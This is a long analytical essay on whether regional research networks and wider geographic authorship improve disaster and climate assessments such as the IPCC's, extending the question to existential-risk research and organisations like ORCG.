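A network can produce research that the rest of the field ignores. In a 1995 article, the geographer Kenneth Hewitt criticised an American sociologist for discussing the 1985 Mexico City earthquake without citing a single Mexican author. In the same article, Hewitt wrote that some of the most innovative work on disasters concerned poorer countries, and gave 11 examples, all written in English by North American or European academics.

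*At Risk* is a more telling case because its authors knew LA RED's members well and praised their work. The first edition, in 1994, cited more than 750 works, 14 of them by Latin American authors. The second, in 2003, cited more than 1,400, and again 14 were by Latin Americans, three of them in Spanish. Researchers in Latin America had published hundreds of texts between the two editions, yet the region's share of the citations fell from about 2 per cent to 1 per cent. At the time, roughly nine in ten of the world's recorded disasters happened in developing regions.

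Language seems to have been the main reason for this. Hostility cannot explain it, and a shortage of research was a weaker explanation in 2003 than in 1994. The language barrier worked in both directions, since Latin American authors also made little use of English, French or German research, even on their own countries. Translation would help South Asian and many African researchers less, because they already publish in English.

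JC Gaillard, a geographer in New Zealand, and other disaster researchers have since argued more broadly that scholars from wealthy countries still lead too many studies of disasters in poorer ones. They say these scholars bring Western concepts, including "vulnerability" and "resilience", that may fit local ways of thinking badly. They think researchers who live in a place should decide what to study there, with support from outsiders. Gaillard has also pressed for a code of conduct for outside researchers who arrive soon after a disaster, when local people have more urgent tasks than answering questionnaires.

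There are good replies to part of this, one being that outsiders can sometimes publish what local scholars cannot. After the 1972 earthquake in Managua, American researchers described how the dictator Anastasio Somoza and his associates profited from reconstruction money, which would have been dangerous work for a Nicaraguan academic. Some outsiders also stay, such as Oliver-Smith, who later joined LA RED. And in a country with very few disaster researchers, a rule that only local researchers may lead would reduce research for years. Universities in richer regions are thinly staffed too. A survey that Holloway and Fortune cite found that fewer than a fifth of Europe's programmes on disaster resilience were more than ten years old.

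Gaillard's argument is strongest where outsiders overlook existing local researchers, as in Mexico, and weaker where there are hardly any local researchers to lead the work. Even in Latin America and the Caribbean, only about 6 per cent of the 1,234 universities offered programmes on disaster risk by 2016. The concept of "vulnerability" came partly from British Marxist geographers, but LA RED's members reworked it to suit their region, and UN agencies then adopted their version.

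### Writers and advisers for the global bodies

The UN disaster-risk office commissions its Global Assessment Report without a call for authors, so people get to contribute largely because someone at the office knows their work. LA RED says its members have consulted for the report, the UN office, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, among others. Andrew Maskrey, who edited the network's first book, later moved to the UN office and led several editions of the report. Holloway wrote a paper on Periperi U for the 2015 edition.

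This arrangement quickly let in ideas that might have had difficulty getting through a formal nomination round. It is also hard for outsiders to check because, unlike the IPCC, the UN office has no list of nominees to compare with the people it chose. Nobody can tell whether it overlooked equally good people who lacked the right contacts.

In 2019 a science and technology advisory group formed to help African governments carry out the Sendai Framework, the UN agreement on reducing disaster losses from 2015 to 2030. Periperi U staff took four of its posts. Djillali Benouar of Algiers became chair, Tarekegn Yehuala of Bahir Dar became secretary, and colleagues from Madagascar and Cameroon took the other two. Two more joined a youth advisory board.

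This was a considerable success for a network that began with four universities and a small pilot grant. African governments could now get advice from people who worked in African universities. But one network held both the chair and the secretary's post, a concentration similar to that around IIASA in the IPCC's work on cutting emissions. A researcher in Malawi, which had no member university, would have found it harder to become known. Periperi U had started to work with the Malawi University of Science and Technology on a World Bank project, and that kind of associate role may be the most practical way for universities outside the network to take part.

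Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR), the international programme based in Beijing, similarly relies on existing institutions. It names some of them International Centres of Excellence, and Periperi U received that title for risk education around 2015. According to IRDR, the centres support the programme's projects and help to sustain it, so the title brings duties as well as prestige. Periperi U still had to find its money elsewhere. LA RED has had a role on the programme's scientific committee and also promoted "forensic" disaster research, in which investigators trace a disaster back to the decisions that put people in danger, such as who allowed building on a riverbank and why.

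The global programme, now in its second phase, routinely covers vulnerability, the subject that 16 people met in Costa Rica to promote. IRDR's *PeriPeri U's Student led Community Risk Assessment in Touws River, South Africa* includes news of an online event on vulnerability for young scientists in November 2026.

### The 2012 special report on extremes

The IPCC's 2012 special report on extreme events and disasters brought the two traditions together. It had 220 authors from 62 countries and went through the usual nominations, reviews and line-by-line approval. Lavell led the first chapter with Michael Oppenheimer, an American climate scientist. Omar Darío Cardona, a Colombian engineer and member of LA RED, led the second with Maarten van Aalst of the Netherlands. These two chapters set out the concepts used in the rest of the report.

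The networks' publications entered the IPCC report along with their researchers. The IPCC's archive of literature for the report includes Lavell and Franco's comparison of national disaster systems (1996), in *Estado, sociedad y gestión de los desastres en América Latina*, which LA RED published in Spanish. It also includes a research plan for the region from ICSU, then the main international council for science, written by a group that Cardona chaired and Lavell belonged to. The plan uses LA RED's distinction between corrective and prospective management. By contrast, Working Group I's AR6 report cited almost only English-language work. Books and reports matter more in the social study of disasters than in climate physics, but having chapter leaders who had edited such books probably also helped.

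The special report changed how the IPCC defined vulnerability and risk. In AR4, vulnerability depended partly on how much the climate changed, so a town could become more vulnerable even if nothing in the town changed. The special report defined risk as a combination of three things: the hazard, such as a flood; exposure, meaning the people and things in its path; and vulnerability, meaning how easily they are harmed. Working Group II adopted this approach in AR5. It gives more weight to poverty, housing and planning, because a government can lower the risk by addressing them even if the rain gets heavier.

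*At Risk* used a similar scheme, as did disaster researchers in many countries, so LA RED should not get all the credit. The report needed disaster specialists, and nearly any of them would have brought some version of the idea. Lavell and Cardona's leadership is better evidence that Latin Americans helped shape a central concept of a global assessment, which few authors from the region had been in a position to do.

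The IPCC gave both authors a formal appointment, a public record of comments and the attention of governments, but it did not train them or pay for the research behind their chapters. By the time it looked for authors, LA RED had existed for nearly two decades, and Cardona had already won the UN's 2004 Sasakawa Award for disaster reduction. An assessment body that wants authors like these has to hope that others have supported them for years, or start supporting them itself.

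### What a case history can establish about cause

Social scientists who study single cases often use process tracing, in which they look for evidence of each step in an explanation and ask what they would expect to find if a rival explanation were true. This test supports the view that the UN's disaster inventory system came from DesInventar. The project started, chose its pilot countries and set out its method before the UN's inventories in other regions. If UN staff had come up with the system independently, one would expect to find an earlier design of their own. Instead, the UN office credits LA RED.

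The same historical method can't establish that the network was necessary, because it provides little evidence about what would have happened without it. A single capable member, such as the seismological observatory in Cali that helped found LA RED, might have built the database alone. Interest in small disasters might also have grown anyway once computers became cheap.

These three cases also cannot show how often regional networks succeed. They are well known because they lasted or left good records, while others may have collapsed after their first grant without anyone writing their history. The three are not independent either, since they shared ideas and contacts, and LA RED may have made the other two easier to start.

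Periperi U could provide better evidence because its universities joined at different times. Four began in 2006, four more joined between 2008 and 2011, and universities in Kenya, Senegal and Nigeria followed by 2014. Researchers could compare changes at universities that had joined with changes at those that had not yet joined, much as they could compare chosen and rejected IPCC nominees. The comparison would still need care because the network presumably invited universities that already had an energetic person in charge.

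Even a careful comparison could measure only what universities produce. An effect on deaths would be nearly impossible to detect, because disaster losses vary so much from year to year. Mozambique had been training disaster specialists for about a decade when two cyclones hit it in 2019, but its losses that year are very weak evidence about whether the training worked.

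## Representation and expertise as grounds for trust

Allan Lavell and Omar Darío Cardona had knowledge of disasters that the IPCC's 2012 special report needed. They also worked in Latin America, whose governments had to approve the report's summary and whose researchers had seldom led a global assessment. The IPCC could therefore have wanted them to make the report more accurate, to make Latin American governments more willing to accept it, or to give the region's researchers a fair share of the work. Each of these reasons needs its own evidence, and they can favour different candidates, but supporters of wider authorship often don't distinguish between them.

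### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Much of the theory goes back to two papers by Cash, Clark and colleagues, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) and *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They asked why decision makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest, and concluded that users judge it in three ways. Credibility is whether users find the advice scientifically sound. Salience is whether it bears on decisions they have to make. Legitimacy is whether they think the people who produced it worked fairly and considered users' interests and circumstances. Users can disagree about the same report, which may be credible to the US Congress but not to farmers in Zimbabwe.

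If one scientist advises one official, the scientist mainly has to find out what the official needs to know, which is a matter of salience. If a second scientist disagrees, the official must decide whom to believe, so credibility also matters. If there is a second official with different interests, the two officials may argue about who chose the questions and whose concerns counted, which is a dispute over legitimacy. The IPCC has hundreds of authors and 195 member governments, so it faces all three problems.

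Cash and colleagues argue that advice must reach a minimum level of relevance, credibility and legitimacy. Strength in one can't make up for too little of another, so a government may ignore excellent science if it thinks the process was unfair. Raising one can also lower another. Letting officials help choose the questions makes the answers more useful to them, but the science may look political. Scientists can protect their credibility by keeping officials out, but they may then answer questions that officials don't need answered.

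Stockholm University's *Strengthening climate action* (2025) describes a plan to involve the UN climate convention directly in deciding what IPCC reports cover. Negotiators would probably get more useful reports, but governments would also have another chance to keep a subject out of the reports.

Wider authorship can sometimes make an assessment more credible, relevant and legitimate. Cash and colleagues give the example of adding developing-country scientists to an assessment that Northern scientists dominate. The added scientists may supply missing knowledge, ask questions that matter to more users and give more countries a sense of ownership. Involving different groups at different stages can also help. The US National Assessment of climate change began with regional groups that discussed what to study, then relied on a more selective group of experts for the analysis.

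The evidence for the theory comes from case studies, two of which concern forecasts of El Niño, the Pacific warming that disrupts rainfall across the tropics. On the US-affiliated Pacific islands, a centre founded in 1994 brought climate modellers together with local water managers and emergency officials, who supplied data and explained what they needed. Southern Africa had no such centre. An institute in New York partly took on that role but struggled as a foreign organisation, and farmers often got forecasts late or could not interpret them. The contrast supports working through local institutions, but the islands also had support from American agencies and universities, so local involvement may not explain the whole difference.

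The theory is also hard to prove wrong. Nobody can say in advance what the minimum levels are, and after an assessment fails it is easy to decide which one it missed. For example, governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment in the 1990s. Cash and colleagues attribute this to low salience, because it answered questions that members of the biodiversity convention cared little about. But Cash and Clark (2001) also report, in *From science to policy*, that some countries, particularly developing ones, were hostile to it. That suggests a problem of legitimacy too, and one failed assessment can't show which problem mattered more.

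### Accuracy and shared errors

The case for expecting better findings from a wider group rests on the errors that similar people share. Suppose each of n authors estimates some quantity, such as future flood losses, with an error whose variance is σ², and the errors of any two authors have a correlation of ρ. If the team averages its estimates, the variance of its error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

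If ten authors trained in similar places and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the error variance of their average is 0.64σ², where σ² is the error variance of each author. Doubling the team to 20 similar authors only lowers it to 0.62σ², but with ten authors whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, it is 0.28σ². Even if each author in this second team had an error variance of 2σ², the variance of their average would be 0.56σ², still slightly lower than the first team's.

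These correlations are invented, and IPCC authors argue about the literature more than they average numbers. The formula shows that recruiting from more countries helps only if the new authors make different mistakes from the existing authors, and shared training could lead both groups to make the same ones.

A proper test of the claim would give differently composed teams the same literature and compare their conclusions with later findings. A dispute over the Amazon comes closer to such a test than most cases. Lahsen (2009), in *A Science-Policy Interface in the Global South*, followed Brazilian, European and American scientists who disagreed about whether undisturbed Amazon forest is a carbon sink, meaning it absorbs more carbon than it releases.

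The scientists measured carbon dioxide with instruments on towers above the trees. These instruments work only when the air is turbulent. On still nights, gas from the forest can drift away along the ground without passing them, so the forest seems to absorb more carbon than it does. A European and Brazilian team measured an uptake of more than six tonnes of carbon per hectare in a year. American scientists and their Brazilian collaborators, working mainly at a single site, corrected for still nights and found that the forest there was releasing carbon.

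In 2000 an IPCC report on land use favoured the large sink and, according to Lahsen, left out the warnings attached to the six-tonne figure. European scientists later agreed that the figure was unrealistically high. By 2006 the Europeans and Brazilians Lahsen interviewed mostly put the uptake at 0.5 to 1 tonne, and the Americans at no more than 0.5.

More Brazilian authors would probably not have prevented the IPCC's mistake, because Brazil's scientists and newspapers tended to favour the larger estimates. The people most sceptical of the six-tonne figure were American. The episode still supports the argument about shared errors. The groups used different sites and methods, had reason to check each other's work, and narrowed their disagreement with separate evidence from tree surveys. A team from any one group would have been less likely to find its own mistake.

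The main objection to the accuracy claim is that nationality is a poor guide to what someone knows. If a chapter needs an expert on night-time air flow over tropical forest, the organizers should look for one, wherever that person lives. Nationality is a better guide when the missing knowledge is local, such as where a city's floodwater goes or why its official records omit the floods.

### Acceptance by governments

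Bert Bolin's question about global credibility and global representation was mainly about acceptance. His full remark, which Slade and colleagues reproduce, referred to countries' policymakers as well as their scientists. The IPCC gave both groups a role, and policymakers take part through government approval of the summaries. Bolin's use of "credibility" included much of what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy. But credibility and legitimacy are connected, because people who can't check the science themselves often judge it by who took part.

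One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees made the same case more bluntly, arguing that half a dozen white European men could write a good report but few people would heed it. On this view, a Bureau should care who is on the author list even if that doesn't change the text.

AR1 is an awkward case for this view. Few of its authors worked in the Global South, yet Bolin (2004), in *Key issues during the first decade of IPCC Activities*, described the report as essential to the negotiation of the 1992 climate convention, which 156 countries signed. Narrow authorship evidently did not stop developing countries from joining a treaty based on the report's findings. But the convention placed the heaviest demands on industrialised countries, so others had less reason to challenge the science. A report that supports demands on India or Brazil will probably face closer questions about who wrote it.

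### Distrust in India and Brazil

In 1999 the political scientist Frank Biermann examined how far international assessments had influenced policy in India. *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?* found that they had some effect, but a limited one. This was partly because too few Southern experts took part, but also because global environmental problems were low on India's agenda and the country had little independent capacity to study them. Biermann recommended wider participation together with more research in the South and more attention to its social and economic conditions. The study therefore does not estimate what adding Southern authors alone would achieve.

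Biermann then looked at whether the distrust was justified. *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations* found that many parts of global assessments did not seem to favour either North or South. In some cases, though, assessments left out information, framed a problem or chose a method in ways that harmed Southern interests. Even a few such cases encouraged many people in the South to think they could not take "international science" at face value. If so, some of the distrust is a reasonable response to what the reports contain, and listing authors from more countries won't remove it.

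Lahsen's study of Brazil challenges Bolin more directly. Most of the officials she interviewed in the foreign and science ministries, which controlled climate policy, were unconvinced that the Amazon was a large carbon sink, and one called the evidence "junk science". They doubted it even though leading Brazilian scientists supported the idea and it promised money. Carlos Nobre, who helped to found the research programme, estimated that Brazil's forests provided services worth between $1.5 billion and $6 billion a year.

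They had some sound technical reasons, including the small number of towers and the problem of still nights. But they also suspected the scientists' motives. Several thought that foreign training and contacts, and the need for research grants, had made Brazilian scientists less able to see Brazil's interests. One central decision maker told Lahsen that someone without a "domestic way of thinking" was "like a parrot".

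Brazilian officials generally regarded their country's climate scientists as first-rate and wanted Brazilians to take part in the IPCC. They trusted the scientists' competence but not their judgement about what was good for Brazil. According to the National Academies, leading theories trace trust to shared values and beliefs, or to predictable behaviour where rule-breaking is penalised. The scientists and officials were all Brazilian, but they wanted different things for the Amazon.

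Policy explains much of the disagreement, since the foreign and environment ministries each held a view of the science that matched the policy they already had. Deforestation caused about three-quarters of Brazil's greenhouse gas emissions, and the foreign ministry wanted to keep it out of international talks. The foreign ministry also opposed carbon credits for preserving standing forest, partly because loggers might move elsewhere. The environment ministry wanted the credits, and some of its officials accepted the evidence for a carbon sink. It also invited Nobre to join Brazil's delegation at the climate talks.

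Lahsen shows that involving respected national scientists is not enough to win a government's trust. But the study concerns a few powerful officials and one research programme, and it can't show whether those officials would have trusted the same claims even less if they had come from foreigners alone.

The Brazilian case also points to a difficulty for programmes that send students abroad. A doctorate from Leeds may help the Malawian hydrologist become an IPCC chapter author, but an official in her own country could trust her less because of it, even if her training had no effect on her views.

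### How an experiment could test the claim

Neither Biermann nor Lahsen could separate the effect of an author list from that of everything else officials knew and wanted, but a survey experiment on trust could. Researchers would show officials the same finding and randomly vary only the description of its authors. One group would read that all the authors came from Europe and North America, another that they came from every region, and a third that they included scientists from each official's own country. Officials would then rate the finding's accuracy and the fairness of the process, and say whether they would use the finding.

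If the second group accepted the finding more often than the first, diversity in general would matter. If acceptance rose only in the third group, governments would mainly want to see their own scientists, as Bolin's remark implies. A fourth version could say that those scientists had trained abroad, to test whether the Brazilian officials' suspicion is common.

Finding enough officials would be difficult. Suppose the true share who accept the finding is 50 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in another. Researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Even two groups would require about 770 officials, or about four from every IPCC member government. Crippa and Bayer's experiment on IPCC authors, which tested a different question, had less than a quarter as many participants.

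A survey of the public could easily be large enough, but most people never have to decide whether to act on an IPCC report. Officials' answers would also be hypothetical, since an official who rates a mixed team highly in a survey might still reject its findings when they threaten an export industry. An experiment would therefore work best alongside evidence from actual disputes like the one in Brazil.

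### Fairness

Someone could reject both previous arguments and still think that wider authorship is a matter of justice. Authors make choices that the evidence doesn't settle. Bolin acknowledged that deciding what counts as "dangerous" interference with the climate, the convention's term, is largely a value judgement, and he wanted politicians to make it. But authors can't leave all such judgements to politicians, as the 2014 dispute over country groups showed. People who will live with the consequences can reasonably object if others always make these choices for them.

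A separate argument concerns fairness to researchers. An IPCC appointment brings prestige and useful contacts, and a good scientist should not miss out because a national office is inactive or a consulate is in another city. This argument would hold even for a technical report with no value judgements.

The relevant evidence for both arguments is whether equally qualified people have an equal chance of appointment, and whether those appointed have a real say in decisions that involve values. Accounts of visa problems, paywalls and meetings where some authors could not make themselves heard are relevant to both questions. Surveys of trust can't settle either argument, because people may dislike a fair process or fail to notice that a process is unfair.

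One objection is that authors have no mandate to speak for their countries. Nobody in Malawi elected the hydrologist, and she may have more in common with her former colleagues in Leeds than with a farmer two hours from her university. Lahsen's earlier paper, *Brazilian Climate Epistemers' Multiple Epistemes* (2002), found that Brazilians in climate science and policy moved between several identities, thinking sometimes as members of an international network and sometimes as people from a country with a colonial past. An assessment can't assume that such authors speak for the nation in either role.

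This objection is stronger against the first argument than the second. Open consultation and government review may do as much to give the people at risk a say as appointing another professor would. Fairness to researchers doesn't depend on whether the people appointed represent anyone, and the remedies for unfairness are open calls, travel money and giving reasons for rejection.

### The case for expertise alone

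A body could also ignore geography and appoint the best-qualified people it can find. Bolin wrote that the IPCC had to attract the best scientists and that the scientific community had to accept its reports. Robert Watson, who succeeded Bolin as chair, argued in a companion piece that the IPCC's credibility came from "involving the best experts in the world" and from rigorous peer review. If governments learn that some authors were not the best available, they have a reason to discount the report.

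Critics of geographical targets also worry about the people appointed under them. Colleagues who think someone was appointed only to fill a quota may give that person little to do. The appointee then gets the title without the influence, and the rest of the team has more work.

Another danger is that scientists become national delegates. When a Bureau asks which country an author represents, it invites governments to think the author owes them something. Crippa and Bayer's results on national ties support this worry only weakly, if at all.

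These objections are serious, but several depend on a narrow idea of expertise. Expertise includes knowing how people in an informal settlement respond to a flood warning, or which rainfall stations stopped working ten years ago. Citation counts measure such knowledge poorly, because much of it is in local reports or has never reached a journal. Watson wanted the best experts, and for that reason he asked for a wider range of people. He thought AR3 had involved too few leading macroeconomists, social scientists who studied equity, and specialists in development.

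Which candidate is best also depends on who else is on the team. If a chapter already has five people who model river floods, a sixth will add less than the first person who has studied drainage in a poor city, even if the sixth has twice as many publications. A Bureau that ranked candidates individually and took the top 15 could end up with a weaker chapter than a Bureau that looked for what the team lacked.

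Appointments become token partly because of what happens after selection. IIED (2026) interviewed nine IPCC and IPBES authors with experience of Indigenous knowledge and recommended involving Indigenous peoples from the scoping stage onwards. People who help decide what a report covers are harder to treat as token members than those who join after the outline is fixed.

Choosing authors for their expertise would not free them from suspicion over their nationality either. The American and European scientists in the Amazon were specialists, yet some of them suspected each other of serving their governments' interests. The American government stood to gain from finding carbon sinks at home rather than in Brazil, and the European Union opposed it over the use of sinks to meet emissions targets. There was suspicion even though Lahsen found no evidence that NASA had pressed anyone for a particular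 result. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the IPCC says it considers geography in order to avoid bias towards a single perspective. A team from several countries can't remove every author's bias, but one country's bias is less likely to go unchallenged.

Choosing authors by expertise alone is still the better rule for some questions, such as how to correct a tower's readings on a still night. The rule would also favour the Malawian hydrologist over a sixth flood modeller, provided the Bureau counted her knowledge as expertise. But it gives no reason to prefer a Malawian modeller to an equally good German one with the same knowledge. To justify that preference, a Bureau has to rely on acceptance or fairness, and should say which.

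## Existential-risk research and the case for wider authorship

An IPCC Bureau can weigh expertise, acceptance and fairness because it has a list of nominees. Existential-risk research has no such body and no such list. If the Malawian hydrologist wanted to study how her country would feed itself after a nuclear war, she would find no call for authors. She would need a job at one of a few institutes, a grant from one of a few donors, or enough spare time to write without either.

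### Where the research is done

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives the first systematic count of this literature. In July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications, for documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". The second term is broader, covering any disaster that could kill a large share of humanity or gravely harm people worldwide. The search returned 3,437 documents. They linked documents that cite the same works, used software to sort them into clusters, and removed clusters on unrelated subjects, such as illnesses that threaten one patient's life, leaving 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

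Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60 per cent of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also had substantial shares. Only a few authors worked outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also includes Mexico, Colombia, Chile, Costa Rica and Turkey.

By comparison, American and British institutions employ 114 of AR7's 664 authors, or 17 per cent. This comparison favours the IPCC, because its Bureaus choose authors partly for balance, whereas Jehn and colleagues counted whatever researchers had published. A count of all climate papers would be fairer. Still, the United States alone supplied almost 30 per cent of AR1's authors, so existential-risk research today is more concentrated than the IPCC was at the start.

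The search's limits affect these shares. Both phrases are English, so it probably missed many studies in Spanish or Chinese. Much relevant research also uses other terms. Jehn and colleagues mention work on global food shocks at the University of Helsinki and decades of research on nuclear war, most of which lies outside their clusters. Including such work would probably lower the American and British share. Including posts on the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, which the search also missed, might raise it. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of the field's researchers and donors belong to it.) The 60 per cent figure therefore describes people who use the field's own vocabulary and is a poor guide to where people study catastrophes in general.

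Existential-risk research has different priorities from the United Nations, a more international body. About a quarter of the field's publications each year focus on AI, while research that Jehn and colleagues cite found that 69 per cent of mentions of existential hazards in the UN's digital library concern nuclear war. The UN's focus may partly reflect its long history of disarmament talks, so the difference doesn't prove that a more international group of researchers would study different risks.

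### Cremer and Kemp's argument

The best-known case for opening up the field, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), came from inside it. Cremer and Kemp worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, two of the field's main institutes.

The case for wider authorship begins with the definition of existential risk. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term in 2002, counts any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, by which he means roughly the highest achievable level of economic productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it died in a nuclear war, but also if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology. Deciding what counts as an existential risk therefore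 involves deciding what kind of future is worth having.

Cremer and Kemp then argue that few people share the values behind this definition. They call these values the "techno-utopian approach" and divide them into three parts. Transhumanism is the view that humans should explore using technology to become something more capable. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should seek the largest possible sum of well-being, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever is best for the very distant future. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The evidence about everyone else is thin, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that far more research is needed on what the world's population wants from the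 far future.

The main institutes for existential-risk research are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires pay for much of their work. Governments have started to listen. By 2021 a report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had referred to Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about them.

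Values also affect what the researchers recommend. In *The Precipice*, Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next century but recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping it. Someone who doesn't think a good future requires such technology might prefer a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp conclude that a small, unrepresentative group should not make these choices for everyone. They want the field to recruit people with different values and backgrounds, and they want citizens' assemblies to judge its policy proposals.

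They also make two practical arguments: that varied groups make fewer mistakes, and that ordinary citizens would reject extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's long-term prospects.

Geography is only a small part of this argument. Cremer and Kemp list nine ways in which the field lacks variety, including nationality, class, religion, ideology and profession. The field could meet much of their demand by hiring anthropologists and religious believers from the United States, who would add more of the variety they want than an economist from Nairobi who had trained at Oxford and shared Bostrom's values. Corbera and colleagues had a similar suspicion about IPCC authors who had trained at the same universities.

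Cremer and Kemp cite the IPCC for its method of breaking down risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and the risks that responses create, which they contrast with the habit in existential-risk research of studying one hazard at a time. They don't mention how the IPCC chooses authors, its minimum for authors from developing countries or its government approval process. They also don't present the method as an example of what wider authorship can contribute, but it is a modest one, because its first three parts came into the IPCC through chapters that Lavell and Cardona helped to lead.

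### Objections and answers

Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Some senior researchers tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending donors. Several funders replied publicly that they would not hold the paper against anyone, and two offered to pay for more criticism. These replies are reassuring, but most researchers outside Britain and the United States would have few other possible employers and might still prefer not to take the risk.

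One critic, a commenter called Rubi, complained that the paper asserted more than it argued and that it ignored the difficulty of including future generations in democratic decisions. This is a real gap, since the people with the most at stake in human extinction may not exist yet. But it is not a strong reason to leave decisions to today's experts, because future people didn't choose them either.

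Another objection is that participation can't settle technical questions, such as how much soot a nuclear war would put into the upper atmosphere. Cremer and Kemp largely agree. They separate the scientific study of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction and of different futures, and want citizens to judge policies rather than replace experts. Countries that hold citizens' assemblies on climate change still rely on the IPCC for the science.

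This answer works for the assemblies but not for the claim that a more varied group of researchers would be more accurate. Cremer and Kemp base that claim partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In the model, a random group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individuals, because the best tend to search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places. The model also assumes that all the solvers are reasonably competent and can tell when a colleague has found a better answer. Researchers who estimate the chance of human extinction can't check each other's answers in this way. The model supports adding competent people who think differently, but it gives much less support to Cremer and Kemp's statement that "accuracy gains from diversity trump gains from improving individual accuracy".

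The worry about competence has more force in a field this small. On this view, the field should first attract able people wherever they live, and geographical balance can wait. The field produced just over 150 documents in 2023. If authors outside the OECD wrote a tenth of them, which may be an overestimate, that would be about 15 documents, or fewer than two for each of the eight hazards that the literature discusses most often. Anyone trying to form balanced teams from published authors would soon run out of candidates.

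But the field doesn't yet look for able people everywhere. Its conferences take place almost entirely in Britain and the United States, as Jehn and colleagues note, and most of the jobs are there too. Someone who cares only about competence should still want to advertise, teach and hold meetings in Bogotá or Nairobi, because a search limited to a few cities will miss good candidates. The two sides disagree about whether a donor should choose a strong applicant in Oxford or a promising but less experienced one in Lima.

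Critics can also point out that the IPCC is slow and cautious, so a report on engineered viruses or AI could be out of date long before such a body finished it. This objection applies more to Jehn and colleagues, who recommend regular assessments on the IPCC's model, than to Cremer and Kemp, who propose no such body. But the worst delays in AR7 come from the rule that governments decide by consensus, and a group could recruit authors from 50 countries without giving any government a veto.

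It is hard to widen the field without making its funding more cautious. Existential-risk research began with ideas that few people took seriously, and a body that needed broad agreement might never have paid for it. A global citizens' assembly might well cut spending on risks from AI or engineered viruses and put the money into more familiar problems. One way to avoid this is to have many independent funders, each free to support work that the others dislike.

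### The 2023 statement on pluralism

In May 2023 the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a workshop on how to accommodate different approaches. Futerman, Beard and colleagues (2023) drew on its discussions in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. They call it "vitally important" to create opportunities for people outside the field's traditional centres, which they identify as the USA and Northern Europe. They want newcomers to take part as equals and the whole community, rather than a few funders, to decide which approaches get support.

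The statement is unusually frank about the drawbacks of building such a community. Doing so would take time and money from other work, cause more conflict, and slow agreement on priorities in the field. People with influence would also have to give some of it up.

However, it sets no target, budget or date. One forum reader asked for a list of what was underrepresented and what should stay that way. Another suspected that "diversity" meant more left-wing environmentalism, which Gideon Futerman, the principal author, strongly denied. A more sympathetic respondent warned that the most assertive dissenters could crowd out quieter ones, as they already had in outsiders' view of the Cambridge institute. The same could happen with geography if one well-connected organisation came to speak for a whole continent.

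Eighteen people signed the statement. Among those who named an employer, only Mónica Ulloa Ruiz, of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, worked for an organisation focused on a region outside the traditional centres. Ulloa also translated it into Spanish.

Since then, the signatories have mostly pursued separate projects. Florian Ulrich Jehn led the 2025 review, which recommends regional research hubs, money for researchers outside the most active countries, and a study of why the field lacks diversity. Its nine authors, including Kemp, all worked in the United States, Britain, Germany or the Netherlands. SJ Beard has co-edited two collections of writing on existential risk. The Oxford institute that co-hosted the workshop no longer exists. The signatories' commitment had no target, so it is hard to say whether they have kept it, but judging by the review's figures, a great deal remains to be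 done.

### A Spanish-language organisation and its funders

The clearest attempt to build a centre elsewhere is the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which began in February 2023 as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. It connects officials in Spanish-speaking countries with experts on advanced AI, biological threats and food supply. ORCG argues that every country has to prepare, because many global risks could start anywhere and no country can protect all of humanity alone.

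ORCG is small but productive. *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023) lists four reports and four academic articles from its first year. One of the reports was a joint project with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an American organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Seven people signed the recap, which gives a rough idea of ORCG's size.

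In 2024 the organisation surveyed biosafety professionals in nine Latin American countries and published a new edition of its main report on the region, with a prologue by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico. It also took part in a meeting on global catastrophic risks at UNAM, Mexico's national university. ORCG (2024) lists several partners in Britain and the United States, including the Cambridge institute, so the organisation has been able to combine regional work with ties to the field's existing network.

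Much of ORCG's AI work concerned Europe. With money from Longview Philanthropy, it helped to draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act, and it wrote a report on European supercomputers. This work fits its remit, since Spain is Spanish-speaking, but it means that money for a Spanish-language organisation does not all go to Latin America.

The other main donor was Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker with close links to effective altruism. Its notice *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer* records $212,510 over two years for a website about AI risk scenarios. A second notice, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI policy work*, records $110,000 for policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. Open Philanthropy had helped to found an American research centre on security and technology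 with a single grant of $55 million, about 170 times the two grants combined.

At the end of 2024 ORCG had money for AI until the end of 2025 but lacked secure funding for its other work. It later made an emergency appeal for at least $55,000 within a month, to find out whether donors wanted the rest to continue. ORCG offered them three projects:

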